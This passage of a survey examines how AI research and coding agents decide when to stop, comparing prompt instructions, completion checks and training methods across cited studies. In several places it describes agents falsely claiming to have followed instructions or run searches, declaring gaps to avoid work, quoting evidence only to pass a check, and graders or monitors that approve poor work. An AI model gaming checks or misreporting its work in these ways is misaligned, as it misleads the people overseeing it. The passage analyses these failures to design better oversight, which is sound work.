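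- Budget: the prompt combines the permission with the limit of eight actions, a counter of those remaining, and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong.
- Price: the prompt adds to the budget that each search deducts 0.05 points and a right answer earns 1.
- Running count: the agent sees its own judgment of each result and the number of useless ones in a row, and must decide whether to continue.

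In another condition, the enforced rule, the harness itself removed the search actions after five useless judgments in a row, so the agent could only answer.

Whether an agent succeeded doesn't show why it stopped, so the team also compared runs at the same step. Suppose five results have come back. In some runs the agent judged all five useless, and in others it judged only the third useful. If agents answer in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, the difference, which the researchers call Δ, is 0.30. Δ is positive when agents stop because useless results have accumulated, zero when they stop at a fixed time, and negative when they answer more often after seeing something useful, which can be reasonable.

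The table gives success averaged over the six ways the tool behaved, with Δ in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Stated rule | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
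| Budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Price | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Running count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | Not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that telling agents more changes when they stop but not the evidence they use to decide. The positive Δ values for the enforced rule are expected, since the harness stops the agent based on exactly the evidence that Δ measures. The useful result is that success also rose under this rule.

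#### Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

Permission alone made Qwen3-8B stop too early. When the source recovered after three failures, the model answered before receiving any genuine result on 55% of questions. The other two models' behavior hardly changed.

Given a budget of actions, these models often answered only when they reached the limit. When the source never worked, 51–79% of their answers came on the last permitted action. Doubling the limit moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled tool calls, but did not improve success.

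Only Llama-3.1-8B followed the stated rule, and only partly. The two Qwen models answered early regardless of their own judgments. Showing them a running count did not help them use the evidence to decide when to stop either. The count raised Qwen2.5-7B's success considerably, but the model achieved this by stopping early regardless of the results.

The budget did reduce one form of premature output. After one or two failed results in a row, Qwen2.5-7B answered at 34% of its decisions under the basic prompt, but at only 4% with the budget in the prompt. When only the first result failed, the budget raised its success rate from 16.0% to 40.7%, because the model was still working when the tool recovered. Qwen3-8B rarely gave up early under the basic prompt, answering at 1% of the same decisions, but this rose to 30% with permission and 9% with the budget. The same instruction can therefore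 make one model answer later and another answer sooner. The budget prompt combined a limit, a counter and a scoring warning, so the experiment does not show which of them made the difference.

#### Larger models

Qwen3-32B responded somewhat better. When the prompt stated its budget, it answered around the sixth action instead of waiting for the deadline. It also partly followed the stated rule and the price. But under the budget prompt, it stopped as often after finding useful evidence as after finding none. With twice the budget, it made 46% more tool calls for no gain.

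Switching on the model's reasoning mode, a setting rather than an instruction, made it answer much earlier. When the source failed twice and then recovered, the model answered before getting any genuine result on 47% of questions, compared with 2% without the mode. Its average success rate across four kinds of source still rose from 46.4% to 54.0%, because it often knew the answer. An early answer from memory would be less likely to be right on questions about recent events or a particular firm's contract.

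The team tested the stated rule and the price instruction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 200 questions. Success was 51.8% with the basic prompt, 56.1% with the stated rule, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the price instruction. The price instruction raised success by making the model answer nearly every question, even when the source was broken. The comparison slightly favours the two instructions because their runs included fixes for formatting errors that the other runs lacked.

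Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, but it still used up its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The researchers did not test any of the instructions on this model, so the experiment does not show how the strongest current models respond to them.

#### Limits of the experiment

Stating the budget in the prompt is a good remedy when searches are free for the user. On several models, it was at least as successful as the enforced rule. But an agent that stops only when it reaches the limit uses the whole budget, which matters when searches are expensive or the limit is generous.

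The enforced rule can also cause premature output. The team set the threshold at five useless results because it was designing for sources that recover within three failures. When a source recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%.

The main experiment used short questions and a broken source that returned obviously irrelevant text. In further tests with the open models, the source returned unhelpful paragraphs on the right topic, or the right pages with the key facts removed. The models were less reliable at recognising that these results were useless, and they still rarely acted on their judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, they answered on at most 23% of questions. When the key facts were missing, the budget prompt raised success more than the enforced rule did.

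The agent that wrote the office plan also had relevant but incomplete results, though it could have found the missing fact by opening the help page. An instruction that fails to make an agent leave a broken source might still make it open one more page, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### General principles and specific rules

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested instructions in a more realistic setting. They looked for three kinds of waste in coding agents: rereading code the agent had already seen, rewriting nearly identical scripts, and rerunning tests when nothing had changed. They then compared two sets of instructions in the agents' system prompts, the standing text that comes before a user's request.

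A model wrote one set of instructions from records of past runs, with 23–41 specific rules for each agent on problems such as failed text substitutions and permission errors. The researchers wrote the other set, which had seven general principles. These included stating a concrete hypothesis before retrieving code and rerunning a test only after the code had changed or new evidence had appeared.

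The team tested four combinations of agent and model on two benchmarks, with 300 tasks in all. The seven principles cut the average cost by 8–42% in six of the eight settings, more than it normally varies between runs. The specific rules cut it by more than the normal variation in three settings, by 9–22%. The principles reduced the share of tasks solved in only one setting, from 75.0% to 73.5%.

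Hu and colleagues suggest that general principles transfer better to new tasks. The two sets also had different authors and content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality. It does show that a few sentences in a prompt can greatly change how agents search. However, it measures only the waste from searching too much, and the same principles might make an agent that reads too little read even less.

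Agents in the study also probably obeyed one instruction in form only. Claude Code's system prompt includes "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary". Its agents rewrote similar scripts in 21% of tasks, compared with 51–68% for an agent without the instruction, but most of the scripts they rewrote were throwaway ones that were never saved as files. Claude Code also has better editing tools, which may explain much of the lower figure.

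### Advice that changes with the model

Developers' prompting guides have moved between urging persistence and restraining it. OpenAI's *GPT 5 prompting guide* included a prompt telling the agent to keep going until it had completely resolved the request, and to research or deduce the most reasonable approach when uncertain. Because the agent is allowed to deduce, it can still make an assumption that spoils its plan. For users who wanted faster answers, the same guide suggested a clause letting the model proceed even if it might not be fully correct.

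OpenAI then warned that GPT-5.1 could be concise at the expense of completeness, and again recommended stressing persistence. For research with GPT-5.4, *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommended adding a few targeted prompt blocks, including one on handling empty results. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers to reserve words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, and to give conditions for when the model should search or keep working.

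OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* supplies a prompt against settling for a partial or "helpful enough" solution to save effort, because GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask the user a question. It also supplies a prompt to limit testing, because the model tests small code changes more broadly than necessary.

Prompts that encourage persistence are risky because they instruct the model to infer what the user wants and to do the authorised work before asking. In Tao and colleagues' study of ambiguous requests, agents that asked did far better than agents that guessed. OpenAI's prompt is better suited to reversible work with a clear aim than to a plan that depends on facts only the user knows.

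Anthropic's advice has shifted similarly. A 2025 sample prompt for long tasks told its Claude 4 models to continue working systematically until they had finished. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the company recommended softer wording. A research note, *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026), quotes the company's explanation that prompts written to make older models use their tools more might make these newer models overuse them.

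Anthropic tells developers to delete instructions that ask Claude Opus 5 to verify its work. The model does so without them, and Anthropic reports that removing them saves tokens with no loss of quality. Anthropic also reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

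An instruction that kept last year's model from stopping too early may make the next model search too much. A developer who changes models needs to retest the old instructions by removing them one at a time to see which still help.

### Two prompts for one plan

The following prompts illustrate the differences for the office plan. They are illustrations, and no study has compared them. The weak version is:

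> Write a detailed plan for moving our office's files from our old storage provider to the new one. Research the topic thoroughly and use at least ten sources. Make sure the plan is complete and professional.

The stronger version is:

> Plan the move of our forty-person office's files from our old storage provider to the new one. We will use your plan to choose the date we cancel the old contract, and we cannot reverse the cancellation. Before writing, find out how much data the old provider lets us export per day, whether the new provider accepts the exported format, and what will happen to links we have shared with clients. Add any other question whose answer could change the method or the date. For each question, give your answer, the page you opened and the passage that supports it. An excerpt from search results is not enough. When you have a draft, search for facts that would make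 the plan fail, such as limits, fees or incompatible formats, and revise it if you find any. You may stop before answering every question if several different searches have found nothing new, or if only we can supply the answer. In that case, list each open question, what you tried, which steps depend on it and who could settle it.

The weak prompt tells the agent to be thorough, but the only targets it sets are a count and the appearance of thoroughness. Ten pages of general advice on file migration would meet both. The stronger prompt sets no number of searches and instead tells the agent that the research will inform a decision the firm cannot undo.

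The questions named in the prompt direct the agent to facts it can't get from general knowledge. Inviting the agent to add more questions reduces the risk that the manager has left something out, although the agent may add only easy ones.

Asking the agent for a page and a passage lets the manager check each answer in a minute. It would have exposed the one-weekend timetable, because no passage supports it. The agent could still cite a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support the answer, so someone has to read what it cites.

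Without the search for contrary facts, an agent that has settled on a one-weekend file migration may keep finding articles about fast migrations. Those articles can only confirm the plan, while a query about export limits could change it. The prompt names the kinds of fact to look for because the agent could otherwise comply with a token search for "problems with file migration."

Permission to stop lets the agent say so when an answer is not available. Without it, the agent may keep searching without result or invent an answer. This permission is also the riskiest part of the prompt, since permission to answer without conditions made Qwen3-8B stop too soon. The illustration adds conditions and requires a record of what the agent tried. However, the smaller models mostly failed to follow a stated stopping rule, and an agent might claim several searches after making only one.

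### Measured effects and practitioners' advice

Controlled experiments indicate that stating a budget in the prompt changes when agents answer, sometimes by preventing very early answers. This evidence comes from short questions and mostly from small models. Other controlled experiments indicate that general principles in the prompt can make coding agents search less wastefully, but that result concerns excessive searching rather than premature answers.

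Anthropic's effort rules and the persistence prompts in both companies' guides rest on practitioners' reports. These reports deserve some weight because the companies watch their models on far more tasks than any published study covers. But the companies change models, tools and prompts together, and they publish few of the comparisons behind their advice. Lists of questions, tests of sufficiency and statements of purpose are supported mostly by reasoning about how such instructions should affect the agent's decision to deliver. Testing one of these instructions would require giving an agent the same research tasks with and without it, then checking whether any additional searches found facts that improved the deliverable.

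## Completion checks enforced from outside the agent

A prompt leaves the decision to stop with the agent, which can ignore an instruction or falsely claim to have followed it. A completion check gives part of that decision to the harness or a second model, which tests the deliverable before accepting it and makes the agent keep working if it fails. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) points out that a program outside the agent can reopen the run after the agent has stopped, which a prompt cannot do.

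Most completion checks follow the same algorithm:

1. Before the work starts, write down the conditions for completion and the evidence that would satisfy each one.
2. Let the agent work until it tries to deliver or the budget runs out.
3. When it tries to deliver, test each condition.
4. If every condition holds, accept the deliverable. Otherwise, send the agent the unmet conditions and return to step 2.
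5. If the budget runs out, end the run and hand over the work with a list of the unmet conditions.

The conditions come first because an agent that sets them after writing a draft can choose ones the draft already meets. The budget limit is necessary because the agent may be unable to meet a condition, for example when nobody has published the information.

Systems differ in who writes the conditions and who tests them. Software can use a fixed rule to test some conditions, such as whether the trace shows that the agent opened a page. A persuasive draft cannot influence such a rule, but it takes a person or a model to judge whether the page supports the plan. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a commercial system in which the developer writes a rubric, or list of criteria, and a grader model with its own context window tests the work against it. The loop runs for three rounds by default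 and twenty at most.

### A check on the office plan

Suppose the agent planning the office's file migration has to answer five questions, with evidence for each, before the harness accepts its plan. This time it has opened several pages, but two of its answers lack the required evidence.

| Question | Evidence required | First attempt to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How much data does the firm have to move? | The total in the firm's account, or a figure from the manager | Met: 7,000 GB, from the account page |
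| 2. How much can the firm export per day? | A passage from the old provider's help pages that gives a limit or rules one out | Not met: an excerpt from search results |
| 3. Does the new provider accept the exported format? | A passage from each provider naming the format | Met: both name the same format |
| 4. What happens to links shared with clients? | A passage from the old provider about links after an account closes | Not met: a general article on moving files |
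| 5. How long can the firm retrieve files after cancelling? | The clause in the old contract | Met: 30 days |

The harness can use fixed rules to confirm that the agent opened each cited page and that the quoted passage appears there. A second model then judges whether the passage answers the question. The agent receives this message:

> This plan is returned because only three of the five questions have sufficient evidence. For question 2 (daily export), you cited an excerpt from search results without opening the page. Open the old provider's help page and quote the passage that gives a daily limit or rules one out, then check the one-weekend transfer against it. For question 4 (shared links), the article you cited does not cover this provider. Quote the provider's own statement on links after an account closes. If several different searches do not settle a question, mark it as open and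 list what you tried, which steps of the plan depend on the answer, and who could supply it.

The agent opens the help page and finds a cap of 200 GB per day, so moving 7,000 GB will take 35 days. The firm can retrieve files for only 30 days after cancelling, so the agent moves the cancellation to the end of the transfer. It finds nothing about shared links, so it marks that question as open, suggests asking the provider's support team, and adds a step to replace the links before the account closes. On the second attempt, the harness accepts four answers and one documented gap.

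A message such as "do more research" would have given the agent no reason to open that particular page.

### Conditions for each research step

*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the software company Salesforce that sets conditions for each part of a report. A model first writes an outline of sub-questions and looks for gaps in it. A planner then groups the sub-questions into research steps and assigns an agent to each. Each agent starts its step by writing its own termination criteria, then searches until it judges that it has met them. After each batch of steps, the system compares the results with the outline and can add further steps, up to a fixed number of rounds.

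One published example concerns projections of Japan's population aged 65 and over. The criteria require the number of people and their share of the population in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, as well as the growth rate for each decade. The agent must consult three named organisations and note where their figures differ.

The team tested the system on reports that prepare sales staff for meetings with ten different customers. The standard was a checklist of 124 questions that experienced sales staff had helped select. Each answer received a score from 1 to 5, where 4 or higher meant it was specific enough to be largely ready for use. The researchers then removed parts of the system, which ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

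| Version | Answers scoring at least 4 | Average score | Public search calls | Internal search calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.1% | 4.31 | 327 | 90 | 47 |
| No termination criteria | 73.7% | 4.02 | 224 | 64 | 43 |
| No review of the outline | 70.8% | 3.94 | 216 | 65 | 42 |
| No outline | 67.3% | 3.80 | 198 | 57 | 40 |
| Steps run one at a time | 76.4% | 4.10 | 368 | 112 | 222 |

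Without the termination criteria, agents made 31% fewer search calls, and about ten fewer answers per report reached a score of 4. This is the most direct evidence that conditions set in advance can prevent premature output in research reports. The version that ran its steps one at a time made more search calls than the full system but scored lower, so the number of searches alone does not explain report quality.

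It is less clear whether the criteria matter more than the outline. Choubey and colleagues say that removing the criteria causes the largest loss, which fits their figures only if the next two rows each remove one more component than the row above. If each row removes a single component, the outline matters more. The team tested only ten customers and does not report how much the scores vary between runs.

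The check is also only partly outside the agent, because the same agent writes the criteria, searches, and decides whether it has met them. But the system does have the agent write down the criteria before it has a draft to defend.

The system writes its outline before any search, an approach Li and colleagues criticised in the WebWeaver paper. Choubey and colleagues argue that early searching pulls a report towards whatever is easy to find. Both risks are plausible, but the experiment cannot show which is worse because it includes no version that searches before outlining.

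### Reopening a run the agent has ended

Srinivasan and Paragiri place the check in a separate program, called the monitor, that starts the agent and watches it work. When an evaluation has finished and its result files are complete, the monitor sends a summary to a judge model, which assesses whether the agent has fulfilled the terms of the task. The monitor can then do nothing, send the agent a correction, or reopen a run that the agent has ended. A run counts as finished only when the monitor records it as finished, even if the agent has already delivered a final report.

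The task was to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in different regions of the world. The agent could use inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant growth, but could not write special rules for named regions. The judge had to examine where each proposed formula improved or worsened the predictions, as well as its overall score.

In one run, the agent produced two formulas with nearly identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The first lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. An agent choosing by overall score would have taken the first formula, but the judge rejected it and the second was accepted.

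The researchers compared the monitor with two prompts. The first required regional checks and detailed records. The second added a paragraph instructing the agent to draw on mechanisms from other fields, which led the agent to combine several mechanisms sooner. But with either prompt, the agent tended to settle on the first defensible mechanism and write its report after one shallow pass.

The monitor kept the search going after the agent tried to stop. In one run, the agent tried to stop at a formula whose improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, and the monitor blocked it. In another, the monitor made the agent try untested combinations. That run still ended with the original formula, but the extra work gave better support for the negative result.

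These are accounts of individual runs, and Srinivasan and Paragiri do not establish how often the monitor changes an outcome. One of their strongest formulas came from a run without the monitor. The agent and the judge had separate contexts and roles, but both used GPT-5.5, so they could have shared blind spots.

### Evidence required before a code change

A check can also apply before the agent delivers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, present ECLoop, which tests whether a coding agent has examined enough of a project before each edit and before the final submission. The agent can read files, search and run diagnostic commands without restriction. The system works as follows:

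1. A model reads the report of the fault and the structure of the project, then writes conditions such as "inspect the functions that call the one you edit".
2. Software links each condition to particular files and functions, and discards conditions it cannot test. It has to make some of these links later, because it does not know which function the agent will edit.
3. After every step, fixed rules work out from the trace which conditions the agent has satisfied. The agent sees the rest.
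4. When the agent tries to edit or submit, ECLoop holds the action if a relevant condition is still unmet and names the missing evidence. After three holds on the same target, it lets the action through and records the gap.

Xu and colleagues ran two models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with and without ECLoop.

| Model and harness | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in tokens |
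|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

This is the best-controlled comparison, because the model, prompt and tools stayed the same within each row. When the models in mini-swe-agent instead reviewed their own finished patches and revised them up to three times, their success rates fell by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points.

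ECLoop's ability to hold an action seems to matter more than its reminders. GPT-5-mini solved 68 of 100 sampled tasks with the full system, 63 when ECLoop did not show it the list of missing evidence, and 58 when ECLoop could not hold its actions. It also solved 58 when a prose summary replaced the precise conditions. The sample is small for differences of this size, but the results fit the earlier finding that agents often fail to act on a stated rule.

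ECLoop confirms only that the agent has seen the relevant code, so the agent can still misunderstand it. The system also depends on a clear description of the fault. SWE-bench Verified provides better descriptions than many real projects, so ECLoop's conditions may be less useful elsewhere.

### Anthropic's feature list and separate evaluator

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes agents that built an application over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Late in a project, an agent would see that much of the application already existed and declare the job done.

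Anthropic therefore had the first agent list every feature the finished application needed. For a copy of the company's chat website, the list had over 200 features, each with testing steps and initially marked as failing. According to Seven Mental, a set of notes in Chinese on Anthropic's work, later agents could change only whether a feature was marked as passing, and could not edit or delete the tests. The list made unfinished work hard to overlook, but the agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed.

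In the system Anthropic described in March 2026, a separate evaluator decided whether each stage was complete. It applied tests it had agreed with the builder beforehand by opening the running application in a browser, clicking through it as a user would, and checking the database. It graded the range of features, how well they worked, the visual design and the quality of the code. If any grade fell below its minimum, the builder had to revise the stage.

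Anthropic's engineer compared this harness with a single agent by asking both to build the retro video game maker. The single agent's application looked finished, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a game the engineer could play, although a wall blocked part of one level. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) reports that the full run cost about $200 and took about six hours. It cost more than twenty times as much as the single agent's run.

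One pair of runs cannot show how reliable either approach is. The full harness also had a planner, so the evaluator was not the only difference. But the logs list specific faults that the evaluator found by using the application, including a programming error that had passed the automated tests.

#### The same kind of check on a research brief

Anthropic uses a similar division of roles for research. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) presents a run in which one agent wrote a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars and a grader checked its seven required topics. The grader opened every cited page, searched for the quoted words, and judged whether they supported the claim.

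The writer made 18 searches and page visits before its first attempt, which failed on two topics:

- The section on demand charges, the fees based on a charging station's peak power use, gave no figure. The rubric required a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs.
- The section on a named operator cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The rubric required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US financial regulator.

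The writer added a charge of $20 per kilowatt and replaced the article with a document from the regulator's website. The grader accepted the charge but rejected the document because it was a press release that EVgo had filed there. On the third attempt, the writer cited EVgo's annual report, and the brief passed about 13 minutes after the start. This revision improved the source but left the reported loss of $126.7 million unchanged.

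### How completion checks fail

If the model that writes the conditions has no information about export caps, its conditions will not require the agent to look for one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ECLoop runs this risk because the same model writes the conditions and repairs the code. ECLoop reduces the risk by first consulting the project's structure, then adding more specific conditions once the agent proposes an edit. Choubey and colleagues compare results with the original outline, which can reveal an unanswered question but is unlikely to reveal one that the outline omitted.

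A longer list doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Prabaker and Wilson report that the first agent's list of hundreds of features sometimes forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Someone who has moved an office's files before could supply better questions. If nobody like that is available, Nowicki and Bhat recommend giving a model a good example of the deliverable and asking it to turn the example's strengths into criteria.

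The judge may also approve poor work. Anthropic found that agents reliably overrate their own output, and that a separate evaluator is easier to make strict. But its early evaluators found real faults, classed them as minor, and approved the work. They also tended to test only the obvious functions. An engineer had to read the evaluator's logs, find judgments he disagreed with, and revise its prompt over several rounds.

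Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will approve everything if the rubric allows it. A grader asked to check that a brief covers demand charges can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief. They advise making the grader produce evidence, such as the figure and the page it came from. Even their strict rubric appears to have let outdated figures through. It required EVgo's most recent annual or quarterly report, but the grader accepted figures for 2024 in a May 2026 run. US-listed companies report every quarter, so newer figures would almost certainly have been available.

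A lenient grader does more harm when the agent can retry. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts an inadequate plan 30% of the time, independently at each attempt, and the agent's revisions do not improve the plan. The grader then has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of accepting the plan within three attempts, and is almost certain to accept it within twenty. Real errors are not independent, since a grader that misses a fault once will often miss it again. But the loop ends at the first acceptance, so the agent has no later round in which to correct a wrong acceptance, as it usually can after a wrong rejection with just one more round.

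An agent may also gather evidence only to pass the check. It could open the provider's help page and quote the export cap, but leave the one-weekend timetable unchanged. A rule that tests only for the visit and the quotation would accept this. Nowicki and Bhat's rubric forbids a similar shortcut, in which a writer replaces a dead source with a copy on another website. A better check for the office plan would make the agent use the evidence as well as cite it, by requiring the length of the transfer to match the amount of data divided by the daily cap.

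Rigid conditions can also exclude useful evidence. The criteria for Japan's population projections rule out academic papers and news reports. An agent that followed them would ignore a paper pointing out an error in the official figures.

Finally, a check can keep an agent searching for information that is not available. In the study of fire predictions, the permitted inputs left out possible causes such as lightning, wind and fires started by people. More checking could not supply them, so the most useful result was a record of what the agent had tried and why it failed. Nowicki and Bhat note that if a grader gives the same feedback in every round until the limit, the writer cannot act on it and the extra rounds are wasted.

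A harness can accept a documented gap when the same condition fails twice and different searches have found nothing new. This serves the same purpose as the enforced rule in the study of sabotaged search. But an agent could declare a gap to avoid the work, so the harness should confirm from the trace that the agent ran the searches it lists.

### Costs and components that become unnecessary

ECLoop reduced the cost per task by 1.5–10.2%, after counting the model call that writes the conditions. Its fixed rules require no further calls. Xu and colleagues attribute the savings to agents spending less effort on unsupported edits. In the Salesforce system, agents with termination criteria made 45% more search calls than agents without them, but the reports took only four minutes longer because many steps ran in parallel.

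Anthropic's twentyfold increase in cost paid for much more than a check. The full harness planned the application, built a more ambitious set of features, and tested them over ten stages. The extra cost of at least $190 is justified if the resulting application is worth that much more than the single agent's broken one.

A newer model can make some of this expense unnecessary. Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting many parts at once, but he could not match the original performance or tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, he stopped dividing the build into stages and moved the evaluator to the end. By then, the harness no longer used the context resets that earlier models had needed because of context anxiety.

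The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as a recording button that did not record. But Anthropic concluded that the evaluator was now needless overhead on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, though it still helped on tasks at the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic's own tests of its commercial grader fit this pattern. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the grader raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The announcement does not describe the tasks or give the number of runs.

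ECLoop's results suggest that a check does not necessarily correct a smaller share of failures when the model is stronger. MiniMax-M2.5 gained fewer solved tasks than GPT-5-mini, but it also had fewer failures to correct. ECLoop reduced the number of unsolved tasks by 27% and 17% for GPT-5-mini in the two harnesses, and by 20% in both for MiniMax-M2.5. Both models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so these results don't show how much ECLoop would help those.

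## Training an agent to recognise when it has enough

A completion check can send an agent back to work, but the same agent may stop too early again on the next task. Developers can instead train the model to recognise when it has enough evidence.

The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples of good behaviour. Developers would collect runs that ended in a right answer and train the model to stop where those runs stopped. By that point the agent has enough evidence, but the conversation is also usually long, and the last message may sound confident. A model that learned to stop at length or confidence would match the examples, but on a new task it could stop before finding the fact it needed.

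### Pairs that differ in one exchange

CaRT, a method that Liu, Qu and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, counters this with pairs of nearly identical conversations that call for opposite decisions. The aim of the training is to maximise the average of the discounted reward described in the first section:

E[ Σ γ^t × 1{a_t = terminate} × r(x, y_t) ], summed over steps t = 1 to T

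- x is the problem, such as a patient's case.
- t is the number of the step, and T is the most steps allowed.
- a_t is the model's choice at step t, either "continue" or "terminate".
- 1{a_t = terminate} equals 1 if the model stops at step t and 0 otherwise, so only the step where it stops counts.
- y_t is the answer at that step, and r(x, y_t) is the score for its quality.
- γ is the discount for delay.
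- E is the average over problems and over chance variation in the runs.

In the medical version, separate models ask the questions, play the patient and make the diagnosis. The model in training only decides when to stop. The team built its examples in six steps:

1. A diagnostic model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the conversation up to each point and makes 50 diagnoses. The share of right ones is the success rate at that point.
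2. The team looks for a point where one question and its answer raise the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.
3. GPT-4o writes a different question to replace that one. The team repeats this until the changed conversation has a success rate below 30%.
4. The original conversation gets the label "terminate" and the changed one gets "continue".
5. GPT-4o writes a reason for each decision.
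6. The team fine-tunes the model on both conversations, with the reasons placed before the decisions.

In an invented pair of cases, a patient has a racing heart, and after six questions the diagnostic model is right 24% of the time. In the original, the seventh question is about what an episode is like. The patient describes a sudden terror that comes without warning and passes within ten minutes, and the success rate for "panic attack" rises to 82%. In the changed copy, the seventh question is about high blood pressure in the family. The patient's father has it, and the success rate stays low, at 22%. It makes sense to stop in the original because the description points to one diagnosis, and to continue in the copy because a racing heart still has several possible causes.

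Both conversations contain seven exchanges, so a rule based on length would make the same decision for both and get one wrong. Length is still a partial clue in the full training set, because the team added shorter excerpts labelled "continue" to the 1,950 paired conversations until 80% of the 4,780 examples had that label.

The labels also depend only on whether the current evidence supports a diagnosis, whereas the value-of-information rule depends on how much another question would improve it. The two criteria agree when the missing fact is available. The team chose problems that a diagnostic model could solve at least 20% of the time with full information, and dropped test conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%. The tests therefore don't show whether the model would give up when nobody can supply the missing fact.

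### Results in diagnosis and mathematics

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared it with the untrained model and with a version fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary examples. They also compared each model with a fixed stop. If a model stopped after eight questions on average, the fixed stop ended every conversation after about eight. Because both asked the same number of questions overall, any advantage came from choosing the right conversations to end early.

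On new cases similar to the training data, CaRT beat the fixed stop, while the other two models roughly matched it. On skin conditions, which differed from the training cases, CaRT kept a smaller advantage and the other two fell below the fixed stop. The paper graphs these success rates without giving exact figures. CaRT also stopped most often at the decisive exchange, but only 51 of the 261 test conversations on cases similar to the training data had one.

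In three example conversations, the untrained model rarely stopped, whatever information the conversation contained. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, regardless of the case, which is a shortcut that learning by imitation encourages. After training on the pairs, its likelihood of stopping rose sharply at the points where the success rate jumped.

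Removing parts of the method showed that the pairs contributed most and the written reasons less. Asking the model to state its confidence helped the simpler versions slightly but did not significantly improve the full method. Further training with reinforcement learning made conversations longer.

The value of the written reasons is less certain than the paper's summary implies. The team tested the models on the 51 decisive conversations and a changed copy of each. The untrained model made the correct decision 56.7% of the time, the model trained on pairs without reasons 84.9%, and the full CaRT model only 66.3%. The researchers suggest that the version without reasons had fitted this kind of case too closely. To support this, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and it did best with full CaRT, at 77.4% against 64.5%. That test had about 31 conversations, so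 the difference is four conversations.

In mathematics, the model decides when to stop reasoning and answer. Changing one step rarely alters the result, so the team paired each good stopping point with an earlier point in the same solution. The "continue" example is therefore always shorter, so the pair no longer rules out length as a cue. The model trained with CaRT still solved more problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and used fewer tokens, than the untrained model or one given ordinary fine-tuning. The team trained separate models for medicine and mathematics, so the transfer to skin conditions is the only evidence that the skill carries over to new material.

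### Correcting the agent's stops during training

CaRT trains a separate judge of someone else's questions. DeepControl, the method that Xiong and colleagues present in *Adaptive Information Control*, trains the agent that does the searching. During training, a controller scores the usefulness of each search:

usefulness = 0.5 × novelty + 0.5 × effectiveness

Novelty is low when the results resemble passages from earlier searches. Effectiveness measures how much the new evidence raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The controller tracks this with the average log probability per token. A rise of 0.3 or less scores 0, a rise of 3.0 or more scores 1, and values in between scale linearly.

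Suppose a search has a novelty of 0.2 and raises the logarithm by 1.65. Its effectiveness is 0.5 and its usefulness 0.35. If it raises the logarithm by nothing, its usefulness is 0.1. The controller uses these scores in two ways:

- **Forced stop:** after two searches in a row with a usefulness below 0.2, it tells the agent to stop searching.
- **Forced continuation:** if the agent tries to answer although its last two searches scored at least 0.3, and the logarithm for the correct answer is still −2.0 or lower, it tells the agent to search once more. A value of −2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

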